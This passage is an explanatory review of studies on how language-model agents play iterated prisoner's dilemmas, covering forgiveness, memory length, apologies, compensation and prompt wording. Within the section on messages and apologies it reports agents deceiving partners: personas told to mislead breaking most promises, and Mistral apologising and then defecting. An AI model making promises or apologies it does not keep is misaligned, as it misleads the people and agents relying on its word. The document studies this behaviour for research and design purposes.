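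This looks like grim trigger, but the test can't fully distinguish a grudge from good play. After its early defection, the partner cooperated whatever GPT-4 did, so GPT-4 earned 90 points by defecting and would have earned 72 by forgiving. GPT-4 was also told the number of rounds, which gave it another reason to defect. Still, it cooperated in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated, scoring 80 points when it could have scored 100 by defecting. The early defection seems to have affected GPT-4's choices.

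GPT-4 played differently when told more about its partner. It defected in every round when told in advance that the partner would defect once and then cooperate. When told that the partner could make mistakes, it resumed cooperating after the defection, much as people are more lenient when they know that accidents happen.

### Five models after each possible round

A full game shows only the situations that come up, and two cooperative models may never defect on each other. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) therefore described the previous round to the model and asked for its next move. They asked five models about each of the four possible previous rounds 50 times, and did the same for the opening move. The prompt called the options L and R and did not mention a prisoner's dilemma. The answers give the probabilities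 that make up a memory-one strategy.

All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation. The table shows how many times out of 50 they cooperated in the other situations, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0:

| Model | Opening move | After CD (only the partner defected) | After DC (only the model defected) | After DD | Closest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
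| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat |

Forgiver, or (1, 0, 1, 1), defects only if, in the previous round, it cooperated and its partner defected. GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4, was as unforgiving as GPT-4, but the other four models would all return to cooperation in some situations, so Akata and colleagues' result evidently doesn't hold for language models in general.

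In an endless game, all five strategies are partner strategies. With a 1% chance that the game stops after each round, only those of GPT-4o and Llama are still equilibria. A partner that always defects against Claude's strategy, Forgiver, alternates between earning 5 and 1 points, because Forgiver tries cooperating after every round of mutual defection. In an endless game, this averages exactly 3 points per round, the same as cooperating. When the game can stop, it lasts about 100 rounds on average, and the defector expects 301 points, only one more than from cooperating, because it starts with a 5. GPT-5's strategy fails for the same reason. Gemini's fails because it sometimes opens with a defection, which matters once the game can end.

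A firm would probably care more about two other numbers, which can be calculated from the same probabilities. One is what a constant defector earns per round against the strategy in a long game. The other is how often two copies of the strategy cooperate if each makes a wrong move 1% of the time.

| Strategy of | A constant defector earns | Two copies cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.00 | 75% |
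| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.18 | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 3.00 | 96% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.72 | 96% |

Forgiver recovers badly from mistakes when it plays a copy of itself. If the buyer defects by accident, the supplier punishes it while the buyer cooperates. The buyer then punishes the supplier for defecting alone, and the two keep alternating as tit-for-tat players do. One mistake starts this alternation and the next always ends it, so they spend about half their time alternating. GPT-5's strategy returns to cooperation much sooner because it often keeps defecting after its own mistake. Both sides then defect in the same round and go back to cooperating together.

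Pal and colleagues also ran ten-round games between every pairing of models, in which the models saw the full history. No model defected except GPT-5, which did so in the last round when it knew that round was the last. These games alone would not have revealed how the models respond to defection.

### What a second round changes

Pal and colleagues repeated their questions, this time showing the last two rounds. GPT-5 used the extra round to tell an unprovoked defection from a punishment for its own earlier defection. It never cooperated after a partner's defection that followed mutual cooperation, but it cooperated in 46 of 50 cases if it had defected on the partner the round before.

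Llama was more lenient when it saw two rounds instead of one. With one round, it cooperated after 13 of 50 defections. With two, it cooperated after 38 of 50 if both players had cooperated in the round before the defection, and after none if the partner had defected on it twice in a row. This resembles tit-for-two-tats and has the same weakness, since a partner that defects every other round can earn about 3.7 per round. Llama's and Gemini's strategies were no longer equilibria, while the other three models' strategies were still partner strategies.

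Claude became harsher. If the partner had defected on it two rounds ago, it now defected in all 50 cases even when both had cooperated since. It also stopped making immediate amends for an unprovoked defection of its own. If both the buyer and the supplier follow these answers and the buyer makes one mistake, the game goes like this:

| Round | Buyer | Supplier | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | 3, 3 |
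| 2 | D (mistake) | C | 5, 0 |
| 3 | D | D | 1, 1 |
| 4 | C | D | 0, 5 |
| 5 | D | D | 1, 1 |
| 6 | D | C | 5, 0 |
| 7 | D | D | 1, 1 |

Rounds 4 to 7 then repeat until someone makes another mistake. Each player averages 1.75 per round during the quarrel, compared with 2.5 when the same model sees only one round. These results are calculated from separate answers, and Claude might behave differently in a real quarrel. But they suggest that a designer can't predict from the length of the record alone whether an agent will become more forgiving.

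### Messages, apologies and compensation

In the experiments above, partners could not explain their moves. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, let agents send each other one sentence per round. All agents ran on Gemma-3-12B, a small Google model from 2025. Each game lasted 30 rounds, and the researchers flipped 10% of intended moves at random. Each agent had a hidden persona. The neutral one tried to maximise its own payoff, the benevolent one avoided taking advantage of its partner, and the deceptive one was told to mislead. Every pairing played 15 games with messages and 15 without.

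In one game without messages, a neutral agent defected in round 6 to test its neutral partner. The two then retaliated in different rounds, and by round 20 both had given up on cooperating. In a game with messages, two neutral agents both defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote that it hoped they could both cooperate from then on, and both cooperated in round 18.

Across all games, messages raised the neutral persona's probability of returning to cooperation after mutual defection from 0.09 to 0.22. If that probability stayed constant during a run of mutual defection, an agent would take between four and five rounds on average to try cooperating again with messages, and about eleven without them. Recovery was still slow with messages, perhaps because the agents had too little reason to repair the relationship. The prompt gave only a 70% chance of another round, which implies games of about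 three rounds.

Messages help only if the sender means them. Neutral agents broke about 1% of their promises to cooperate, while deceptive agents broke 84%. A partner that could compare past promises with past moves would soon notice the difference, but the agents in this experiment saw all the earlier moves and only the latest message. The furniture maker's agent could avoid this problem by storing each promised delivery date next to the actual one.

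*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) found that messages sent before play mostly made the behaviour of four small models more persistent across four games. That need not mean more cooperation, since mutual defection can persist too.

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested apologies with larger and newer models. They told two copies of a model how the last round had gone and let each decide whether to apologise. Each then saw the other's decision and chose its next move. In some trials the agents also knew the outcome and the apologies of one earlier round. The table shows how often each side cooperated after the first agent had apologised:

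| Model | Apologiser, after defecting alone | Its partner | Apologiser, after mutual defection | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 79% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 99% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 49% | 50% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always apologised after defecting and then cooperated, but their partners often punished them anyway if they had defected alone. Claude's apologies carried some information, since it cooperated only 41% of the time after a lone defection for which it did not apologise. Mistral's apologies were misleading, since after mutual defection it cooperated 49% of the time if it had apologised and 94% if it had not. When its only history was that its partner had just defected on it, both copies of Mistral apologised and then defected in all 30 trials.

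Claude apparently reciprocated apologies as well as moves. After defecting alone, it apologised about 70% of the time if both sides had apologised in the previous round, but only 23% of the time if only Claude had.

Some broken promises were unintentional. In some trials Claude proposed "cooperating with mutual OptionA" and then chose option A, which was defection. An agent that does this may have misread the payoffs, and a partner that records the episode as a lie would then draw the wrong conclusion.

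In a second experiment, agents could back an apology with compensation by taking over some of the partner's penalty points. After defecting alone, Gemini paid in 8 of 30 trials, and both sides then cooperated in all 8. In the other 22, it apologised without paying and cooperated every time, but its partner defected in 18. GPT-5.5 paid in 29 of 30 trials, and all 29 led to mutual cooperation. Claude reached mutual cooperation in 3 of the 14 trials in which it paid and 9 of the 16 in which it didn't. Mistral paid in all 30 trials and reached mutual cooperation once. The agents chose when to pay, so these figures don't prove that paying affected cooperation. Each trial ended after one more move, before either side could break a restored agreement.

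*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) includes one test in which a partner defected and then made a concession. Each agent chose a number, and a higher number took more at the other's expense. The researchers made one agent raise its number to 5.6 in round 6, and the other retaliated by choosing 5. In round 7 they made the first agent lower its number to 2.5, and the other immediately returned to its cooperative level of 3.75.

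### How reasoning models lose track of a partner

Reasoning models write out their reasoning, so researchers can check a model's beliefs about its partner as it reasons. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small model from 2025. It played 250 games of 30 rounds against five fixed opponents and was shown the last ten rounds. The researchers cut off its reasoning after each sentence and asked what kind of opponent it faced and what it would do next.

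| Opponent | Probability of the best move before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 27% | 83% |
| Always defect | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 71% | 35% |

Reasoning made play much worse against tit-for-tat, the only opponent in the table that rewards a return to cooperation. In 95% of the rounds where the model's reasoning concluded with a misidentification of a tit-for-tat partner, it had identified the partner correctly earlier in the same reasoning. In one example from round 10, the model identified its partner as tit-for-tat with near certainty. It then reread the log, reached its own defection in round 3, abandoned the correct identification and defected.

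As mutual defections filled the log, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a constant defector. Its probability of defecting rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 73% in the last ten. Ten rounds of mutual defection look the same whether the partner is retaliating or always defects, so the mistake isn't simply poor reasoning. The model could tell the two apart by cooperating once. This would lose 1 point against either partner, but against tit-for-tat it would then gain 2 points in every later round if the model kept cooperating. The prompt gave a 70% chance of another round, so trying this raises the model's expected score if the probability that the partner is tit-for-tat is more than about 21%. In the last ten rounds, the model's own estimate of that probability averaged 43%.

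The partner was defecting in response to the model's own defections, but the model didn't take this into account. Qwen made a similar mistake in Jung and colleagues' games when it summarized its partner's behavior as an average cooperation rate. It may help a purchasing agent to store what it did just before each late delivery.

### How much depends on the wording

Pal and colleagues also added single sentences to their prompt and left the payoffs unchanged. The numbers show how many times out of 50 each model then cooperated after mutual cooperation:

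| What the added sentence asked for | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Outscoring the partner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| Exploiting the partner to the full | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximising its own points | 0 | 12 | 15 | 50 | 50 |
| Considering fairness | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Defecting is a reasonable response to an instruction to exploit the partner. The effect of "Maximize your own number of points" is more worrying, because the original prompt already told the models that their reward was their total number of points. Repeating this as an instruction turned Claude from a reliable cooperator into a constant defector. Researchers often include such a line. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), for instance, includes an example prompt that tells the model to maximise its total points. Two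 studies could therefore report opposite dispositions for the same model if only one of them used the line.

A prompt detail that hardly changes the incentives can still change a model's strategy. When the prompt mentioned a 1% chance of stopping after each round, Llama switched from generous tit-for-tat to grim trigger. Claude played Forgiver even when the stopping chance was 50%.

The story used to present a game also affects how much models cooperate. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) used published cooperation rates for three models in four games to compare two descriptions of the same payoffs. Describing the game as sharing between friends instead of as business raised cooperation by about 31 percentage points. Researchers also choose how to write the history into the prompt, and *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) lists this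 among the things they should vary.

Some tendencies persist when the prompt is reworded. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 29% when partners kept changing. Most models did not make this adjustment, and several kept cooperating by default. Changing the labels and instructions did not remove this difference between models and people. However, four of Pal and colleagues' five models mostly or always defected when the prompt said there would be no further interaction, and *CoopEval* also found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot games. Models may respond when told explicitly that the game is over, but not when their partner changes.

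Immediate retaliation is the most stable response in Pal and colleagues' data. They tested 30 combinations of model and wording using the original prompt, four competitive sentences and the neutral "Play like a pro". In 29 of the 30, the model never cooperated right after its partner had defected on it. Whether it cooperated again later varied much more between models and wordings. Sentences about fairness or the partner's welfare made some models cooperate again immediately. Apologies and payments may do the same. In Ufeoshi and colleagues' compensation experiment, GPT-5.5 cooperated in 58 of 60 cases after its partner had defected on it, whereas GPT-5 never did so in Pal and colleagues' original test. The two experiments also used different models, payoffs and prompts, so the difference can't all be attributed to the apologies.

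A firm therefore can't predict its agent's behaviour from a published strategy. A purchasing agent is probably instructed to get the best terms, which is closer to "Maximize your own number of points" than to a neutral prompt. Its developers could test it with those instructions and a log showing one late delivery, to see whether it ever goes back to paying on time. They would have to repeat the test whenever they changed the instructions or the model.

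## What a longer history does to language models

In most of the experiments described so far, models saw one round, two rounds or the whole of a short game. An agent that works for a year builds up a much longer log. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of longer histories by having copies of the same model play each other and showing each copy the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. They used seven open models, released between 2023 and 2025, in four games of up to 500 rounds, and ran every combination three times.

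One game was a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 300, 200, 100 and 0. In the public goods game, each of three players keeps a point or puts it into a pool, and all three share one and a half times the pool's total. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. If the claims match, both get that amount. If not, both get the lower claim, and the player who claimed more also gives 2 points to the one who claimed less. In the trust game, two players earn 10 each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect, but one can earn 20 by defecting on a cooperator. The models were told in the prompt that there was a 99% chance of another round and that they should maximise their long-run total payoff. They had to reason in writing before each move.

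The table shows how often models cooperated, in percent, for a few of the 28 combinations of model and game. The column headings give the number of past rounds the models could see.

| Model and game | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47 | 99 | 92 | 36 | 23 | 12 | 21 |
| Mistral-7B, prisoner's dilemma | 82 | 100 | 97 | 94 | 96 | 91 | 85 |
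| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3 | 83 | 93 | 99 | 58 | 14 | 7 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B, public goods | 4 | 90 | 83 | 71 | 63 | 57 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveler's dilemma | 26 | 98 | 89 | 50 | 35 | 10 | 8 |

With no history, most models seldom cooperated, as the theory predicts. Cooperation rates ranged from 3% to 82% in the prisoner's dilemma, and none was above 15% in the trust game. One or two visible rounds raised cooperation sharply in most combinations. In 18 of the 28, it then fell as the history grew, which Liu and colleagues call the "memory curse". Between 2 and 80 visible rounds, cooperation fell by more than 20 percentage points in 15 of these combinations and by 3 to 12 points in the other three, all with Mistral-7B.

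The cooperation rate of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model from 2025, fell from 92.1% to 20.6% in the prisoner's dilemma as more past rounds became visible. Most of the drop came early: the model cooperated 85% of the time with 3 visible rounds and 36% of the time with 5. The larger GPT-OSS-120B cooperated fully in the same game with 1 to 80 rounds visible, but its cooperation collapsed in the trust game.

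Incentives may explain part of that contrast. In this prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 100 points by defecting and loses 100 in a round of mutual defection, so one round of punishment is just enough to deter defection. In the trust game, a player can gain 10 points by defecting and loses only 6 in a round of mutual defection.

The other ten combinations stayed at 95% or more once the models could see at least two rounds, except that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B dipped to 90% in the trust game. Liu and colleagues describe all ten as staying at 95% or more whatever the memory length, which overstates the result. Five of the ten are in the prisoner's dilemma.

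### What the averages leave out

The researchers changed how many rounds the models saw, but the models' own moves determined what was in those rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models cooperated in practically every round once they could see at least one past round. Their 80-round logs therefore showed almost only cooperation, and they had no reason to retaliate. These results don't show how the same five models would respond if their partner had defected. GPT-OSS-20B defected occasionally even with one visible round, so its copies had some defections to react to.

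The cooperation rate can also overstate the damage. In the traveler's dilemma, only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation. Qwen's rate there fell from 89% with two visible rounds to 8% with 80, but its average payoff fell only from 4.85 to 3.97, about what two players earn if both always claim 4. Mistral's rate in this game fell from 25% to 17% while its payoff stayed at 3.1. The longer history did hurt GPT-OSS-20B in the prisoner's dilemma, where its average payoff dropped from 189 to 114, close to the 100 it would get from constant mutual defection.

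Some averages also combine very different runs. With 40 visible rounds, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 34% of the time in the traveler's dilemma, with a standard deviation of 47 points across its three runs. One run near 100% and two near zero would give these figures. A long history apparently made each pair keep to whatever pattern it had fallen into by chance.

### Four tests of the cause

A model might do badly with 80 rounds because the prompt is long, or because of what the prompt contains. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds on display in the trust game but replaced the older ones with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The last column of the table gives the results when only the latest two rounds were real:

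| Model | 80 real rounds | 2 real rounds, nothing else | 78 invented rounds and 2 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5% | 51.2% | 84.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 28.7% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9% | 50.8% | 97.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2% | 45.0% | 87.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8% | 37.8% | 45.4% |

The models saw 80 rounds in both the first and last columns, so length alone can't explain the collapse. The middle column shows the effect of hiding the older rounds. All five models cooperated more with the invented history than with no older history, so a good long record can increase cooperation. The effect faded as the researchers put real rounds back. With 40 real rounds, the five models cooperated between 11% and 32% of the time.

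In the traveler's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 42% of the time when all the filler was cooperative, but 3% when the filler mixed fully cooperative rounds with fully uncooperative ones. Mistral's cooperation rate fell from 52% to 29%, and the other three models stayed above 90%.

These tests support the view that the content of the history matters, but they don't provide a remedy. If the furniture maker filled its log with made-up on-time deliveries, a supplier that had been late all year would look almost perfect.

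The second test paired agents with different memory lengths. In the trust game, one copy of a model had a memory of 2 rounds and the other had 80. The copy with the longer memory cooperated less for all five models tested. The gap was widest for Llama-4-Scout, where the short-memory copy cooperated 32% of the time and the long-memory copy 4%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the long-memory agent is the "toxic component" of the pair and call the other a forgiver.

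A firm that owned the forgiving agent might see this differently, because the two cooperation rates imply that its agent cooperated while its partner defected in at least 28% of all rounds. The study doesn't report what each side earned in these pairs. The short-memory copy was always Player 1, and the game's payoffs depend on the player's role, so role may account for some of the gap in cooperation.

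The results were less consistent in the three-player public goods game. When one player had the longer memory, cooperation fell from 47% to 28% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 76% to 62% for Mistral, but rose from 83% to 89% for Llama-4-Scout. When two players had it, the rates were 16%, 56% and 90%, respectively. Cooperation for Llama-4-Scout dropped to 46% when all three players saw 80 rounds.

In the third test, the researchers told the models to give only their move, without written reasoning. At 80 rounds, this raised cooperation in 17 of the 28 combinations, lowered it in 4 and left it unchanged in 7. Cooperation rose most for Llama-3.3-70B in the trust game, from 7% to 100%. But in the public goods game, Gemma contributed 53% of the time with reasoning and never without it. The two GPT-OSS models still cooperated much less as the history grew. They are trained to reason before answering,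 so they may have kept reasoning without showing it.

The results at length 3 look odd. Without reasoning, Gemma contributed to the public goods pool in 79% of cases at that length and in none at any other. With reasoning, it contributed in 71% of cases at length 3. Several other models' results without reasoning also jump at length 3 towards their usual results with reasoning, so some of the runs meant to exclude reasoning may have included it by mistake.

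Written reasoning clearly lowers cooperation in some games, but removing it can leave an agent that hardly reacts to its partner. With no history and no written reasoning, the models cooperated in 87% to 100% of prisoner's dilemma rounds. They can't have been reciprocating, since they knew nothing about the other player.

A count of words in the models' reasoning led to the last test. Liu and colleagues counted forward-looking terms, such as "future" and "mutual benefit", and terms about risk and past patterns. At 80 rounds, forward-looking terms made up an average of 50% of these terms in the ten combinations that kept cooperating and 34% in the other 18. Words about cooperation became rarer as histories grew, while words about betrayal and risk stayed about as common.

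The word lists make this evidence hard to interpret. "Maintain cooperation" counts as forward-looking, but a model is likely to use that phrase when it is already cooperating. "Consistently" counts as backward-looking, even when it describes a partner that has consistently cooperated. So the ratio may reflect how the game is going as much as how the model reasons.

Liu and colleagues then tried to change the reasoning directly. They selected 1,751 examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game and used them to train a small set of extra weights for Mistral-7B. They chose the examples by their reasoning, not by the move that followed, but 98% of the examples that met their criteria ended in cooperation.

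| Game, with 80 visible rounds | Original Mistral-7B | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3% | 100.0% |
| Public goods | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% |
| Trust game | 34.8% | 100.0% |

The improvement carried over to three games outside the training data. These games had different payoffs, and the traveler's dilemma also had a different label for the cooperative move, so the model had learned more than to repeat one label. It might have learned to think ahead, or simply to cooperate. Training another copy on cooperative examples without the forward-looking reasoning could distinguish these explanations, but the study did not do this.

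In all the reported games, the trained model played copies of itself. An agent that always cooperates would also score 100% in such games, but a partner that always defected would earn 300 points per round in this prisoner's dilemma and leave the agent with nothing. The study never tested the trained model against a defector, so we don't know if it would stop cooperating when a partner took advantage of it. Liu and colleagues present the training as a way to probe the cause, not as a practical solution. Before anyone used it in a purchasing agent, the obvious next step would be to test the model in a few games against a partner that always defects.

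### A hundred agents with short memories

Cooperation can also collapse with much shorter histories. In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) placed 100 agents on a square plane whose opposite edges connect. The agents all ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model from early 2025. In each of 500 steps, each agent chose where to move and whether to cooperate or defect, then played a prisoner's dilemma with everyone within a certain distance. Closer neighbours counted for more. The prompt could include the agent's last one, two or three meetings with each neighbour.

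In the main experiment, every agent had random scores for five personality traits, including agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers also ran the simulation without personalities.

| Past meetings shown | Cooperation with personalities | Cooperation without personalities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.51 |

Even at a memory length of zero, the prompt here listed whether each neighbour was currently cooperating or defecting, which was the move it had just made. The agents therefore had the information that tit-for-tat needs, so their "zero" is closer to a memory length of one. This helps reconcile their high cooperation with the results of Liu and colleagues, whose models mostly defected when they saw no history. Most of those models also cooperated at high rates in the prisoner's dilemma when they could see one round. The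 results differ more with additional history, since a single extra meeting per neighbour reduced cooperation here from 0.90 to 0.26.

The design of the simulation probably made the fall steeper. An agent chose one move per step and played it against all its neighbours, so it couldn't punish one defector while cooperating with the rest. Retaliating against one neighbour also added a defection to every other neighbour's memory. In an example from the paper, an agent with a high neuroticism score has one cooperating neighbour and one defecting neighbour. It switches to defection because it is "anxious about being exploited", which also hurts the cooperating neighbour. A purchasing agent deals with each supplier separately, so it doesn't have this problem.

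The agents also began with random moves, so about half defected at the start, and 3% of later moves flipped at random. Once a neighbour switches back from defecting, an agent that sees only current moves can ignore the defection, but an agent with a history still sees it for a while.

The agents' personalities added to this. When agents could see one past meeting, the more agreeable ones cooperated more often, and the more neurotic ones less often. Some agents were therefore inclined to defect from the start, and their defections entered the histories of everyone around them. Without personalities, cooperation largely held up when agents remembered one or two meetings but fell to about half when they remembered three. The figures without personalities come from only three runs, compared with ten for the main experiment.

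Agents in this simulation could also move away from each other. When two agents both defected, each lost a point, or less if they were farther apart, so an isolated agent did better than one surrounded by defectors. Agents that remembered three meetings had 2.5 neighbours on average, compared with 17.6 for those that remembered none. Random placement would have given them about 3.1, so they seem to have been avoiding each other. Isolated agents still count as defectors in the cooperation rate, even though they have nobody to harm.

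Hishiki and colleagues also scored the tone of sentences about the past in the agents' explanations, from −1 for negative to +1 for positive. The average fell from +0.60 with no history to −0.24 with three meetings. The gap was already present in the first 30 steps, when the averages were +0.49 and −0.09. The researchers take this early difference as evidence that the model itself interprets longer memories more negatively. However, there were so many random defections at the start that longer histories may simply have contained more of them. The revised paper leaves out earlier results for a small Gemma model until the researchers can validate them, so its findings come from a single model.

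### Deleting the record of a constant defector

In the 2026 workshop paper *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues tested whether deleting bad histories helps models cooperate. They used two OpenAI and two Google models, the newest of which was Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played 20 rounds against an opponent that always defected. At round 14, the researchers removed the opponent's defections from the history, cut the history to its last 3 or 7 rounds, or left it unchanged.

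| Change to the history | Change in cooperation afterwards (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None (control group) | −5.4 |
| Opponent's defections removed | −5.1 |
| Only the last 3 rounds kept | −4.4 |
| Only the last 7 rounds kept | −7.0 |

Cooperation did not recover in any group. According to the paper's introduction, erasing the evidence deepened the collapse, but cooperation fell about as much in the control group, whose history was unaltered, as in the others.

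Some agents in the study received the history and others never did. Among those that did, cooperation fell by 10.0 points in the control group and by only 4.2 in the group whose defection records disappeared. Much of this decline comes from counting the opening round in the period before the change. All of these agents cooperated in that round because the opponent had not yet defected. They cooperated 16.8% of the time before the change, but only about 10% excluding that round. After the change, they averaged about 9%.

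The experiment is weak evidence about forgiveness, because the models had nothing to gain from forgiving this opponent. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each cooperative move earned 0 when a defection would have earned 1. The opponent also kept defecting after the deletion, so every window of three or seven recent rounds contained only defections on its side. Testing whether deletion helps models forgive would require a partner that defects for a while and then responds to cooperation.

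If anything, the agents without a history did worse. Before round 14, they cooperated about 34% of the time with a partner that never cooperated in return, compared with 17% for agents that could see its past moves. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated least of the four models, in 4% of rounds before the change and none afterwards, which was close to perfect play against this opponent.

Some agents also wrote reflections on the game, which remained in later prompts even after the researchers had changed the history. Cooperation fell by 8.3 points among agents that wrote reflections and by 2.7 among those that did not. Monoli and colleagues argue that the reflections kept the retaliation going by preserving the agent's reasons for it. But the gap was similar in the control group (7.8 points against 2.9), where the researchers had deleted nothing. It was wider where they had removed the defections (9.3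 points against 0.8), which gives their explanation some support. A purchasing agent could have the same problem if its developers deleted an old late delivery from the log but left a note calling the supplier unreliable.

### A fixed rule and a model that reads

Fixed rules can also respond in opposite ways to the same record. Suppose a buyer has always cooperated and its supplier has defected four times in the last 80 rounds, most recently ten rounds ago. Tit-for-tat cooperates because the supplier's last move was cooperative. The all-or-none rule with an 80-round window defects because the two players' moves did not match in every round. The most forgiving counting strategy that still deters defection cooperates with probability 0.975 if b/c is 2. One can also work out how a longer window would affect a fixed rule. It would not affect tit-for-tat, which uses only the partner's last move.

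A language model receives the whole visible history as text, and any part of that text may affect its choice. Adding older rounds can therefore change how it responds to recent ones, and the direction of the change varies between models. In Pal and colleagues' tests, a second visible round made Llama more lenient after an isolated defection and made Claude harsher.

Models can use a long log in very different ways, as their written reasoning in Liu and colleagues' games shows. In the public goods game, Qwen was given 80 rounds with several defections. It wrote that the players had mostly cooperated, and it kept contributing. Its copies contributed 98% of the time in that condition, so a log of 80 rounds with three players would have contained about five defections on average. That is a little like the furniture maker's log, with one late delivery in 52. The long record didn't hurt there,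 because Qwen treated it much as a counting strategy would.

In the same game with 20 visible rounds, GPT-OSS-20B used a stricter condition and decided to contribute only after both other players had contributed together. If all three copies follow this rule, none will start contributing again, because each is waiting for the other two. In the trust game, Gemma was willing to try cooperating to break a run of defections when it could see two rounds. When it could see 80 rounds, it wrote that its partner consistently defected and saw no reason to change.

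The window also determines how quickly a new pattern can replace an old one. Suppose an agent follows a simple rule and cooperates when at least half the rounds it can see were cooperative. After a long run of defection, an agent that sees 2 rounds needs one cooperative round before it cooperates again, while an agent that sees 80 needs 40. A long window also protects cooperation, because after a long run of it, one defection is half of what the first agent sees but only one eightieth of what the second sees. Such a rule would explain why invented cooperative rounds helped so much, and why some of the averages seem to combine runs of nearly full cooperation with runs of almost none.

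A model might also continue a pattern in the text without drawing any conclusion about its partner. Language models learn to predict what comes next, and after a long list of defections, another defection is a likely continuation. In round 500 of one game, GPT-OSS-20B's entire written reasoning was a copy of the previous line of the log, in which everyone had defected. It then defected again. Liu and colleagues suggest that this tendency contributes to the collapse. We can't tell from the invented records how much it contributes, because cooperative filler would raise cooperation whether the model was judging its partner or continuing a list.

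Studies of agents that follow fixed rules have also had mixed results on memory length. Hishiki and colleagues cite some in which longer memory helped cooperation, some in which it hurt, and some in which the effect depended on the temptation to defect or on who played whom.

### How much the format matters

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* tested whether the format of the history affects cooperation in ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, mainly with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025. The history appeared as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics such as cooperation rates and total payoffs. Most of these changes moved cooperation by less than 10 percentage points. A model that mainly continued patterns in the text might have changed its behaviour a lot.

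The format of the agent's description in the prompt mattered far more. Every version described a strategic player that wants to maximise its payoff, but one used plain prose, one a bulleted list and one a table. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, their cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower with the list than with the prose.

A follow-up in October 2026, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, gives the largest effect of each kind of change for four models, again with copies playing each other:

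| Model | Format of the history | Format of the agent's description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.2 points | 75.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.7 points | 77.7 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.8 points | 36.0 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.0 point | 7.7 points |

The history's format had a statistically significant effect only for GPT-5.2, at 6.2 points. So a firm that carefully chooses a layout for its delivery log could undo the benefit by rewriting the agent's job description.

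The form of a record may still matter. The tests of history format used the prose description, and GPT-5.2 cooperated 98% of the time with that description in the follow-up. Its logs were therefore probably full of cooperation, which would be equally clear in any format. The logs also covered only ten rounds, so no format had to leave anything out. Repeated summaries of a year-long log would lose information, and neither study tested the effect of that kind of loss.

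Both studies also did not vary memory length in the prisoner's dilemma. Das and Dube kept it fixed too, at the last ten rounds, when they tracked a reasoning model's beliefs. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test like Liu and colleagues' on current frontier models.

The results for the seven models tested give little basis for predicting how newer models would behave. Llama-3.3-70B, from 2024, kept cooperating in three of the four games when given a long history, while GPT-OSS-120B, from 2025, did so in only one.

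## Many partners, shared records and changed identities

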